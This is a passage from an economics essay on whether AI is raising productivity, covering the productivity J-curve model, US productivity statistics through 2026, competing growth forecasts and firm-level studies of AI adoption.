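The economist Robert Gordon accepted that computers were improving extraordinarily fast but denied that this had done much for their users. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he attributed part of the revival in productivity growth to the business cycle, since output per hour usually rises in a boom. He found the rest in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, which made up about 12% of the economy. In the other 88%, he found no revival in underlying productivity growth, despite heavy spending on IT.

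He was right that the early gains came largely from the computer industry. In 1997 Americans spent about 1.4% of GDP on IT hardware, and its quality-adjusted price was falling by about 25% a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.35 percentage points of growth a year, without counting any gains from using computers in new ways. His argument that the gains were cyclical held up less well. If the boom had caused them, they should have faded with it, but productivity kept growing fast through the 2001 recession and for a few years afterward, when firms had cut back on equipment and its sellers were in a slump. If delay was the right explanation, users' gains would arrive after spending had peaked, which is roughly what happened. By then, shareholders in the equipment makers were doing badly.

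*Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) reopened the question by testing whether the American manufacturing industries that invested most in IT, leaving out computer makers, became more productive than the others. The evidence that they did was limited and depended on the measure, and it disappeared after the late 1990s. Where these industries did raise productivity, their output unexpectedly fell relative to the rest of manufacturing, and their employment fell faster. If a factory's output falls by 5% and its workforce by 10%, output per worker rises by nearly 6%, but few people would call that factory a technological success.

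This is the most serious challenge to the optimistic account, though its scope is narrower. The study leaves out retailing and wholesaling, which were among the computer-using industries that did best in the surge. Because it compares whole industries, it would also miss an industry in which a few reorganised firms did well and the rest did badly, and the firm-level studies found this pattern. It still undermines the idea that heavy IT spending by itself makes an industry more productive.

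### Why the gain faded

After 2004, labour productivity growth fell back to about 1.5% a year, close to its pace before the surge. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimate that the manufacture and use of IT added about 1.5 percentage points a year to that growth between 1995 and 2004, and less than half as much in 2004–2012.

*Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (Fernald, 2014) showed that the productivity slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis. It was concentrated in industries that made IT or used it intensively, rather than in housing or finance. Fernald interprets the slowdown as a return to normal growth after an exceptional decade.

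A one-off reorganisation, such as retailers linking their tills to their warehouses, would produce the same rise and fade in productivity growth, as the switch to electric motors did in factories. Alternatively, computers themselves may have been improving more slowly. The official price index for microprocessors suggested this, but Byrne and his co-authors thought it badly understated how fast prices were still falling. If they were right, the slowdown had more to do with firms having fewer profitable uses left to find than with the chips.

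An extra 1.5 points of growth a year for nine years leaves output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the later slowdown did not reverse that gain. Much of the gain went to customers as lower prices and better service.

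## The productivity J-curve and AI in the national statistics

When many firms at once reorganise as MacroMed did, the investment their accountants leave out distorts national productivity figures in a fairly predictable way. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson built their J-curve model to calculate the size of the distortion.

### The model, step by step

Ordinary growth accounting calculates measured TFP growth, $g_A$, from counted output $Y$, machines $K$ and labour $L$. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add a third input, $U$, the redesigned work, trained staff and tidied data that statisticians don't count. To build $U$, firms divert people and machines from producing counted output. This investment, $I$, is uncounted output, and the $U$ it builds later becomes an uncounted input to producing everything else.

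True output is therefore $Y+I$, and true TFP growth, $g_{A^*}$, is the growth of $Y+I$ minus the contributions of $K$, $L$ and $U$. The gap between the measured and the true figure is

$$g_A - g_{A^*} = \eta\,(g_A - g_I) + (1-\eta)\,\frac{r_U U}{Y}\,g_U$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of true output that goes into uncounted investment, $g_I$ is the growth rate of that investment, $r_U U/Y$ is what the uncounted capital earns as a share of counted output, and $g_U$ is that capital's growth rate.

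At first, firms increase their uncounted investment from a low base, which makes $g_I$ large and the first term negative. They have too little uncounted capital for the second term to matter, so measured TFP growth is too low. Years later, the stock of uncounted capital is large and firms add to it more slowly. The second term then outweighs the first, and measured TFP growth is too high.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with a fixed number of workers and machines, and its true TFP never changes. In year 1, its firms start moving some workers from their normal work to reorganising around AI. Every 100 the firms put into this reorganisation adds 20 a year to output from the next year on, and the new routines never wear out.

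| Year | Uncounted investment | Extra output from earlier uncounted investment | True output | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | −1.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 100.2 | 97.2 | −1.8% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 100.8 | 95.8 | −1.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.8 | 101.8 | 96.8 | +1.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.8 | 102.8 | 98.8 | +2.1% |
| 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 103.6 | 100.6 | +1.8% |
| 7 | 2 | 4.2 | 104.2 | 102.2 | +1.6% |
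| 8 | 1 | 4.6 | 104.6 | 103.6 | +1.4% |
| 9 | 0 | 4.8 | 104.8 | 104.8 | +1.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 4.8 | 104.8 | 104.8 | 0.0% |

True TFP growth is zero in every row, so the last column is entirely error. Statisticians would report three years of falling TFP and then six years of strong growth, although true output never fell. The formula reproduces the column if it uses the previous year's shares. In year 3, uncounted investment rises by two-thirds, and the two terms are −2.0 and +0.6 points, for a total of −1.4%. In year 5, uncounted investment falls by a fifth, and the terms are +1.1 and +1.0 points.

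Measured growth turns positive in year 4, when firms are still spending as much as before on reorganising. Only an increase in uncounted investment lowers measured growth. If an economy had always spent 5% of its output this way, its statistics would understate output but show roughly correct growth.

### Putting a number on what nobody records

The formula requires an estimate of uncounted investment, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive from share prices. They compared the market value of publicly traded American firms between 1962 and 2017 with the assets in their accounts. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, and a dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) with between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on what else they controlled for. They interpret the excess over a dollar as uncounted capital that accompanies R&D.

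"The Productivity J-Curve" uses a multiplier of 10 for computers and software, taken from earlier studies because comparable firm-level data were not available. One of those studies had estimated about $12 of market value per dollar of computers, with a standard error of $4. At a multiplier of 10, each dollar of software comes with nine dollars of uncounted investment.

One more adjustment lets them work from published data. Statisticians usually take capital's share of income to be whatever wages leave over, which mixes the earnings of uncounted capital with those of ordinary machines. After allowing for this, and assuming that uncounted capital grows as fast as the recorded kind, they get

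$$g_{A^*} = (1-\eta)\,g_A + \eta\,(g_I - g_K)$$

where $g_K$ is the growth rate of the capital stock. The correction raises TFP growth only where investment in a technology is growing well ahead of capital as a whole. R&D spending has been fairly steady for decades, so correcting for it does almost nothing (it lowers the 2017 level of TFP by 1.6%). Software spending kept growing faster than other investment, and correcting for it raises TFP by 12.4% by the start of 2017. Computer hardware adds about 3.2%.

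With all three corrections, American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept the 15.9% figure in the version they published in 2021. The error in measured growth was largest at the end of the 1990s, when uncounted investment in software alone may have hidden as much as 1.25 points of TFP growth a year. These figures depend heavily on the borrowed multiplier. With a multiplier of 2 or 3, the software correction remains visible but is much smaller.

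### What would count against it

The J-curve model makes testable predictions, even though anyone can read a disappointing TFP figure as the bottom of the J.

The formula implies that hiding a full point of TFP growth in one year requires uncounted investment to rise by about 1% of GDP that year, which for the United States in 2026 is over $300 billion. At $150,000 a person, that would be two million more people working on reorganisation than the year before, and hiding another point the next year would take two million more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did a version of this calculation for AI in 2017. GDP growth had slowed by 0.55 points, worth $107 billion a year, and companies were visibly spending $26–39 billion on AI. Uncounted investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times the visible spending to explain the shortfall. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years,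 when AI spending was far smaller. Anyone who attributes flat TFP to an AI J-curve today needs to do a similar calculation.

The model also predicts that measured TFP should accelerate once firms stop increasing their uncounted investment, as it does from year 4 in the toy example. If AI spending flattened for several years and measured TFP did not rise, the J-curve explanation would be hard to defend. There is little evidence on this prediction. Software has the largest J-curve in the paper, but its upswing had not appeared by 2017. Uncounted software investment began to distort the figures in the 1990s and was still holding measured TFP down in 2017, because firms had hardly ever stopped increasing it. Hardware comes closer to showing an upswing. Investment in it slowed after the dot-com crash, and official figures then slightly overstated TFP growth for parts of the next two decades.

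The J-curve model does not explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, and that including uncounted investment makes the drop larger, from 2.20% to 0.71%. The multiplier could have been higher in recent years, which would shrink the drop, but they have no separate evidence that it was.

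They also propose that a technology counts as "general purpose" at a given moment only if investment in it brings sizeable uncounted investment with it. Their evidence for this uncounted investment comes from share prices, and their model assumes that these are correct and that competition is perfect. For AI in 2026, high share prices are therefore weak evidence of hidden capital. Firm-level data offer a better test, because firms that reorganised early should come out of the productivity dip earlier, and researchers have begun to look for this in factories.

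### American productivity since 2023

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Hours worked did not grow. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. The Bureau had first estimated growth of 3.6% for the quarter and, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2.1% for the year. Revisions this large are common. Earlier in 2026 the Bureau lowered its count of hours for six quarters in a row, which by itself raised measured productivity for 2024 and 2025.

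Labour productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. The gains are uneven. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019, and it fell slightly over the past year. Productivity in non-financial corporations rose by 5.0% over the same year, and their profit per unit of output rose by 18.7%. These corporations include the chip designers and cloud companies that benefit from AI spending, so some of their profits come from supplying AI rather than using it.

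TFP has improved much less. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) breaks down labour productivity growth using the San Francisco Fed's quarterly TFP series. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, explains that this series also removes the effects of a more skilled workforce and of the business cycle, since people and machines work harder in a boom in ways that hours worked don't capture.

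| US business, growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Since 2023, extra capital and more intensive use of labour and machines have together added 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth, nearly double their contribution in 2005–2022. TFP growth has risen by 0.2 points. By contrast, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; 冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports INSEAD economist Ilian Mihov's estimate that TFP was falling in 2026. He made the estimate in July, when labour productivity was slowing, and the third-quarter rebound weakens it.

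Part of the weakness in TFP may come from how it is measured. Growth accounting assumes that each new dollar of capital earns an ordinary return, even if the capital is a data centre that opened last month and customers have not yet filled it. TFP is the output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of inputs, so overstating capital's contribution lowers it. If the customers arrive, the error will reverse.

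In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster use a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long spells of fast and slow productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model put the probability of being in a fast spell at about 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. When they ran the same model on data only up to 1997, both probabilities were also rising, with labour productivity again ahead of TFP, and a boom was in fact under way. They see reason for "cautious optimism".

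One matching episode is weak evidence, particularly when economists remember it because a boom followed. A temporary burst of investment would also push labour productivity ahead of TFP, but without a lasting gain. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for hours or for how intensively firms use their inputs, and that the current data look nothing like those from the internet build-out.

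### Is any of it AI?

The timing suggests that AI is not the main cause of the recent pickup in productivity. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup mostly started before generative AI spread. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, about three years after labour productivity began to pick up.

The pattern across industries doesn't help much either. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Li compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2024–2025 with its contribution in 2006–2019. Professional services contributed more than before, but the other three did not improve more than industries that use little AI. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (St. Louis Fed, FRED Blog, 2026), however, reports that since generative AI arrived, output per hour in the information sector has grown much faster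 than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. Both findings can be true, because an industry's contribution to national growth depends on its size as well as how fast its productivity grows, and the two analyses may cover different periods. The information sector also includes software publishing, and according to Carollo and colleagues, the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the sector's gain may therefore come from these companies selling more AI, much as Gordon found that early computer gains came from making computers.

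If AI adoption followed a J-curve, productivity figures would be weak in the industries that adopt AI most. They would also be weak there if AI made no difference, so Li's comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A breakdown of firms by the economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, could. He told Yicai in July 2026 that some firms have become less productive because they hired many people to explore AI and haven't yet mastered it, a majority hardly use it, and perhaps a tenth have worked it out and gained a lot. Suppose firms producing a tenth of output had gained 8% and firms producing another tenth had lost 3%. The national gain would be 0.5%, which matches Furman's rough guess of half a point in total since 2019. Spread over almost seven years, that gain is far too small to detect in quarterly statistics with errors as large as the Bureau's revisions.

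### What data centres add to GDP

AI spending affects GDP long before it affects productivity, because statisticians count a data centre as output while it is still being built. Rubinton and Patro (2026) make this distinction in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*. GDP would rise during construction even if the data centre later stood empty.

Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth, Fortune (2025) reported. He warned against the common interpretation that the economy would have stood still without AI. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more.

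His later estimate is much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) he put the total effect of data centre construction so far at about 0.3% of GDP. Most of the money goes on imports, which add nothing to GDP. When an American company pays $100 for a server made in Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports, so GDP doesn't change. Including the stock market boom that came with the construction raises his figure to about 0.6%. S&P Global had estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about half a point higher than if spending had followed its 2011–2022 trend, but that estimate also covers power construction, software and R&D.

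This boost comes from demand. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson warned in November 2026 that AI investment was adding to inflation, while the timing and size of the productivity gains remained uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). If construction slowed before those gains arrived, the economy would lose the extra demand without yet being more productive.

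### Forecasts that differ twentyfold

Daron Acemoglu made the best-known cautious forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). About 20% of American work, by value, consists of tasks that AI could affect. He assumed that automating 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be worthwhile within ten years, and that costs on those tasks would fall by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a rise in TFP of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The estimate drops to 0.53% if the remaining tasks are harder for AI than those in the early experiments.

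In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same multiplication with their own reading of the evidence and got a median gain of 0.68 points a year, in a range from 0.07 to 1.24. In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists had forecast that AI would add about 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth over the decade after firms widely adopted it. Over ten years, these rates would produce gains of about 7% and 16%, compared with Acemoglu's two-thirds of one per cent. Goldman's forecast would be higher even with the same view of AI, because labour productivity includes the effect of extra capital. Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

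Acemoglu and Aghion agree on the formula but disagree about the inputs, the most important of which is the share of tasks worth automating. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of what computer vision cost at the time. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a task for which AI's computing cost was ten times too high would become worth automating in a little over two years if computing were the only cost. But firms also pay to check the output and connect the model to their records, and those costs don't fall nearly as fast.

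Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on research. Carollo and colleagues say AI is already affecting research, citing the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, the use of AlphaFold in protein research and the AI coding tools that speed up AI research itself. Faster research would raise TFP growth for as long as it lasted, whereas automating a fixed list of tasks raises the level of TFP once.

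Productivity gains so far look too large for the lowest forecast and far too small for the highest. TFP has grown 0.2 points a year faster since 2023 than before, which adds up to 0.7% over three and a half years. If AI caused all of that, it would already have delivered the gain Acemoglu forecast for a whole decade. Carollo and colleagues' evidence on timing makes that unlikely, and in November Furman called the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". Even so, Acemoglu's 0.66% by 2034 now looks more like a minimum than a central estimate, given how much models have improved since he chose his inputs. Growth may still reach the rate Goldman forecast, but it hasn't yet.

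### Will the wait be shorter this time?

Most of what held electricity back before the First World War, such as the lack of cheap power and suitable machine tools, has no equivalent in AI. A firm can get a leading AI model over the internet the day it wants one. According to Rubinton and Patro, 37% of American workers and 55% of all Americans were using generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The models also improve without any effort from the user. Furman argues that firms use such a small part of what existing models can do that productivity would rise for years even if the models stopped improving.

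Factories and offices took a long time to reorganise around new technology, even after they had started using it. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, drew the same lesson in *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026): "Transformations take time." In an Atlanta Fed survey of about 750 executives, respondents perceived larger productivity gains than researchers could find in measures such as company revenue (Bove, 2026, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*). The Atlanta Fed attributed the gap to output that had yet to arrive, but executives may also overrate tools they chose to buy.

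Radiology shows how AI can raise productivity in an unexpected way. In 2020, Brynjolfsson and colleagues knew of no machine-learning system that read medical images in place of a radiologist. AI now reads X-rays and scans, and Mihov says hospitals want more radiologists than before, because a doctor working with AI can get through far more images. To record this gain, hospitals had to keep the radiologists, change the radiologists' work and find patients for the extra scans.

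Rapid improvement in the models could also lengthen the wait. A firm that redesigned its customer service around the chatbots of 2024 may have to do it again for software agents that handle whole complaints alone. In the terms of the J-curve, its uncounted capital wears out quickly, and it has to keep investing just to maintain what it has. A manager who expects this may postpone investing until the technology settles. Software is a discouraging precedent, since it kept improving and firms kept spending more on it, yet after more than twenty years the upward part of its J-curve had not appeared.

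However, AI can do some of the work needed to adopt it, which no earlier general purpose technology could. An electric motor could not draw up a new factory layout, but an AI model can write the software that connects it to a firm's old databases, document procedures that existed only in people's heads, and train the staff. If this makes complementary investment cheaper, the productivity dip should be shallower and shorter. AI will help least where the obstacle is a regulator, a union agreement or a manager who would lose a department.

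Individual firms needed about five to seven years to get the full return on their computers. If that held for AI, firms that began reorganising seriously in 2024 or 2025 would get their full return around 2030. The national figures would follow a few years later, because other firms start later and TFP grows fastest only once about half of production has switched. The gains would then show up roughly ten years after ChatGPT's release, about a quarter of the time electricity took, and they could come several years sooner if reorganising became cheaper. The productivity figure for the third quarter of 2026 is what one would expect if this were already happening, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics sometimes revises such figures away.

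## What studies of firms using AI have found

National figures average the few firms that have rebuilt their work around AI with the many that have bought some chatbot subscriptions. To tell these firms apart, researchers have run experiments on specific tasks, surveyed executives, and compared the records of firms that do and don't use AI. In the experiments, AI often speeds up a task by 15% or more. Yet about nine in ten executives say it has not changed their company's productivity.

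### Experiments on single tasks

The best-known experiments tested models that are now well out of date, so their exact numbers are mostly of historical interest. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* by Alex Imas summarises the experiments up to March 2026. One software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, which let Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14 to 15%. Inexperienced agents gained 30 to 35%, while the most skilled gained very little. Noy and Zhang asked 444 professionals to write documents such as press releases and gave a randomly chosen group ChatGPT. That group finished faster, and graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated their work higher. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which covered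 nearly 5,000 software developers, those with an AI coding tool completed 26% more code changes, but the share of their software builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result. Its researchers had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. Sixteen people are too few to settle how AI affects programming, and the tools have improved a lot since then. But the trial gives reason to doubt studies that rely on people's own estimates of what AI has done for them, which include most surveys of executives.

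Trials published since then mostly find gains. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI support reduced radiologists' mammogram readings by 44%, and the screening found 29% more cancers. In Argentina, 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. The assistant closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education, but most of the gap came back when the participants worked without AI. A smaller trial suggests that using AI can impair learning. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those who learned without it, and saved only about two minutes.

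Because researchers randomly choose who gets the AI, any sizeable difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. But the researchers also choose the task, tell people to use the tool and often train them, and they rarely follow what happens to the rest of the job. A developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it.

Few trials have measured sales or profits. One gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 assistant for five months and found no average effect on either. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better, while weaker ones did 8 to 10% worse. In online retail experiments in 2023 and 2024, customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2%. The retailers had put AI where customers were deciding whether to buy. The Kenyan owners had to judge which of the assistant's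 advice to follow, which is closer to the position of most managers with a new chatbot subscription.

### What executives report

Surveys of executives cover whole companies and can be more up to date. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI in some form, most often to generate text. But 89% of the executives said that AI had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. (The first version, in February 2026, is the origin of a widely repeated figure. In it Yotzov and colleagues reported that "over 80%" of firms had seen no effect on either.)

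Executives chose between bands such as "no impact" and a rise of up to 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted small changes as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%, which gave an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years. Only 11% of firms reported any change, so the average gain among those firms was about 2.6%.

The same executives expected AI to have much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast a productivity gain of 1.4%, or about 2.3% among American firms, and a 0.7% cut in employment. But 60% expected no effect on productivity, and the 12% who expected a gain of more than 5% account for over half of the total expected gain.

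Yotzov and colleagues note that these executives have predicted their own firms' sales and employment accurately in the past. But executives forecast sales routinely. They don't normally have to separate AI's contribution from changes in prices, demand and staffing, and they can't observe how the firm would have done without AI. "No impact" may therefore mean no impact large enough to notice, and a gain of half a per cent would be easy to miss.

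Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 American financial executives to estimate directly how much AI had raised output per worker. The executives also estimated AI's effect on revenue and on the number of employees, from which Baslandze and colleagues calculated an implied productivity gain. For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.5% and let it operate with 0.1% fewer people, the implied gain is 0.6%.

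| Average productivity gain from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' direct estimate | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by their estimates for revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The direct estimates come from Baslandze and colleagues' March 2026 version, which used a slightly larger sample. The Atlanta Fed attributed the gap between these estimates and the implied gains to output that had yet to arrive. In all four sectors they studied, the direct estimates for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026, which is consistent with revenue following the improvement in work by about a year.

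However, the implied gain for 2026 is a forecast by the same people. The same pattern would appear if executives were too optimistic about AI, as METR's developers were. The implied gain for 2025 also depends on executives' judgement of how much revenue AI brought in, not on a measurement from company accounts. Company accounts for 2026 will be a better test.

How firms spend on AI helps explain why the gains are small. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $300,000. That is about $357 and $258 per employee, or between $20 and $30 a month. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at the smaller firms and 54% at the larger ones. Baslandze and colleagues therefore attribute only about 15% of the productivity gain to capital deepening, whereas in the 1990s capital deepening and TFP contributed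 roughly equally to the gains from information technology. This time, the companies that own data centres have made most of the capital investment. *AI, productivity, and work*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, describes firms that use AI as "renting intangible capital from upstream providers".

Renting also helps explain why firms keep paying for a tool that seems to have done nothing. The survey's median firm had revenue of $46 million and 118 employees, or about $390,000 per employee. A gain of 0.6% would add about $2,300 to that. If the firm kept a fifth of the gain as profit, it would earn about $470 per employee on a subscription costing roughly $300, before counting the time staff spent learning to use it. So a gain too small for the executive to notice could still justify renewing. But a firm can also cancel a subscription much more easily than a mill owner could return an electric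 motor.

### What company and employment records show

Studies that compare company records don't rely on executives' guesses, but stronger firms are more likely to buy AI, as they were with computers. Yotzov and colleagues find that larger, more productive and better-paying firms are more likely to use AI.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used confidential Census Bureau data on American factories to look for the productivity dip and recovery that the J-curve model predicts. The surveys covered 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly prediction software, machine vision and AI-enabled robots. Only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021 (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

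McElheran and colleagues estimated that a plant one standard deviation above the average in AI use initially had 1.33% lower TFP, after controlling for plant size, equipment, management practices and other technology. When they compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2%.

The largest estimate is a 44% loss in productivity. It relies on plant managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was holding them back. Plants without this obstacle used more AI, and the method assumes that AI expertise affects productivity only through AI use. The estimate applies only to the plants, about 3% of the sample, whose decision to use AI depended on having that expertise. These plants were 60% less likely than the average plant to keep most of their information in digital form. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the typical factory, but all three methods point to an early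 loss.

Part of the loss came from real disruption rather than uncounted investment. Plants that adopted AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. At plants at least 25 years old, managers also dropped practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with workers on the factory floor and making sure they knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these practices explains about half of the older plants' TFP loss. Workers at MacroMed in the 1990s had kept old habits that no longer suited the new machines, whereas these older plants seem to have lost good habits along with the bad ones.

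Firms that were using AI by 2017 grew faster in sales, employment and labour productivity up to 2021, and younger firms gained the most. The data include only firms that survived until 2021, not any that AI helped put out of business, and McElheran and colleagues don't know exactly when each firm adopted AI. They therefore can't say how long the initial dip in productivity lasted, or whether the later gains have made up for it. This is still the best direct evidence so far that the J-curve occurs inside firms. Subscribing to a chatbot disrupts a company much less than redesigning a production line, so firms that use generative AI only in this way may see a shallower dip.

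European data give a more favourable picture. Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, matched survey answers with company accounts for more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. They used adoption by similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI, and estimate that adoption raised labour productivity in Europe by 4% on average in the short run, without cutting employment. Medium-sized and large firms gained most. This method avoids the bias that could arise if well-run European firms choose AI more often, but the estimate could still include gains from an industry boom that had other causes and occurred on both sides of the Atlantic.

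Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, which Baslandze and colleagues found to be unimportant. The findings probably differ because the studies cover different firms and years. The European surveys ran from 2019 to 2024, and for much of that time a firm that wanted AI had to build data systems and buy software for it. Firms that spent more on training, software and data also tended to have larger gains. According to Imas, each extra percentage point of investment that went to training added 5.9 points to the productivity gain. An effect that large probably also reflects better management at firms that train their staff. The 4% figure therefore seems to describe firms that invested in much more than AI itself.

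A study by Babina and colleagues of American firms up to 2018 gives another reason not to equate growth with productivity. Firms had about 20% higher sales after eight years for each standard deviation of extra hiring of AI specialists, but neither their sales per worker nor their total factor productivity rose. They grew by launching more products, which perhaps partly took sales from rivals.

The most detailed records on generative AI come from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software development, accounting and customer support. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, paid for chatbots and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had used one for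 work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the pay and hours of chatbot users had changed no differently from those of similar workers who didn't use chatbots. The data rule out an average effect larger than 2%, and even daily users saw no effect. Employers that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire or fire differently from those that didn't.

Chatbots may have raised productivity despite these results. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not look at output or profit. A worker who produced more in the same hours for the same pay would not show up in their data, and the employer or its customers would get the benefit. But the study makes it unlikely that by 2024 Danish employers were using chatbots to do the same work in noticeably fewer hours. About 85% of users said they had spent the time they saved on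 other tasks. Some of these tasks were new, such as deciding how colleagues could use AI or checking its output, and time spent checking offsets time saved.

### Use and profits in autumn 2026

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely because researchers ask different questions of different firms. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) report in *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that about 10% of Italian firms used AI in 2024. McKinsey put the share of organisations using it in at least one part of their business at 88% in 2025. At the end of that year, the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses found 18%, while Yotzov and colleagues found 78% among American firms. Larger firms use AI more, so a survey that counts small firms the same as large ones gives a lower figure.

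The trend within a single survey is more informative. By December 2026 the share of businesses using AI in the Census survey had reached a quarter, and more than 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). But many employees use AI only occasionally. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reported that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16% used it daily.

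AI has not brought a corresponding rise in profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. In October, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said AI had produced "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (Peck, 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*). He cited flat revenue per worker and profit margins at S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms. He also said these companies were pulling back on AI spending (Moore, 2026, *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms*).

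Slok's figures rule out a large payoff for the average big company, but they don't show that the payoff was zero. Margins also depend on wages, interest rates, tariffs and demand, and changes in these could easily hide a gain of 0.6% a year. Competition may also have led companies to pass the gains on to customers, as Hitt and Brynjolfsson found with computers. And an average across nearly 500 companies is weak evidence about the few that use AI heavily.

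Executives are nevertheless losing patience. At a dinner Peck attended, one described inheriting a $10 million AI bill without a clear explanation of what it had bought. A recruiter told her that some companies were replacing 20 to 30% of their senior leaders because those leaders couldn't make the change to AI. Even Anthropic listed "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth in its filing to sell shares to the public. Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but they have a reason to do so whether or not AI has made them more productive.

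### From a faster task to a more productive company

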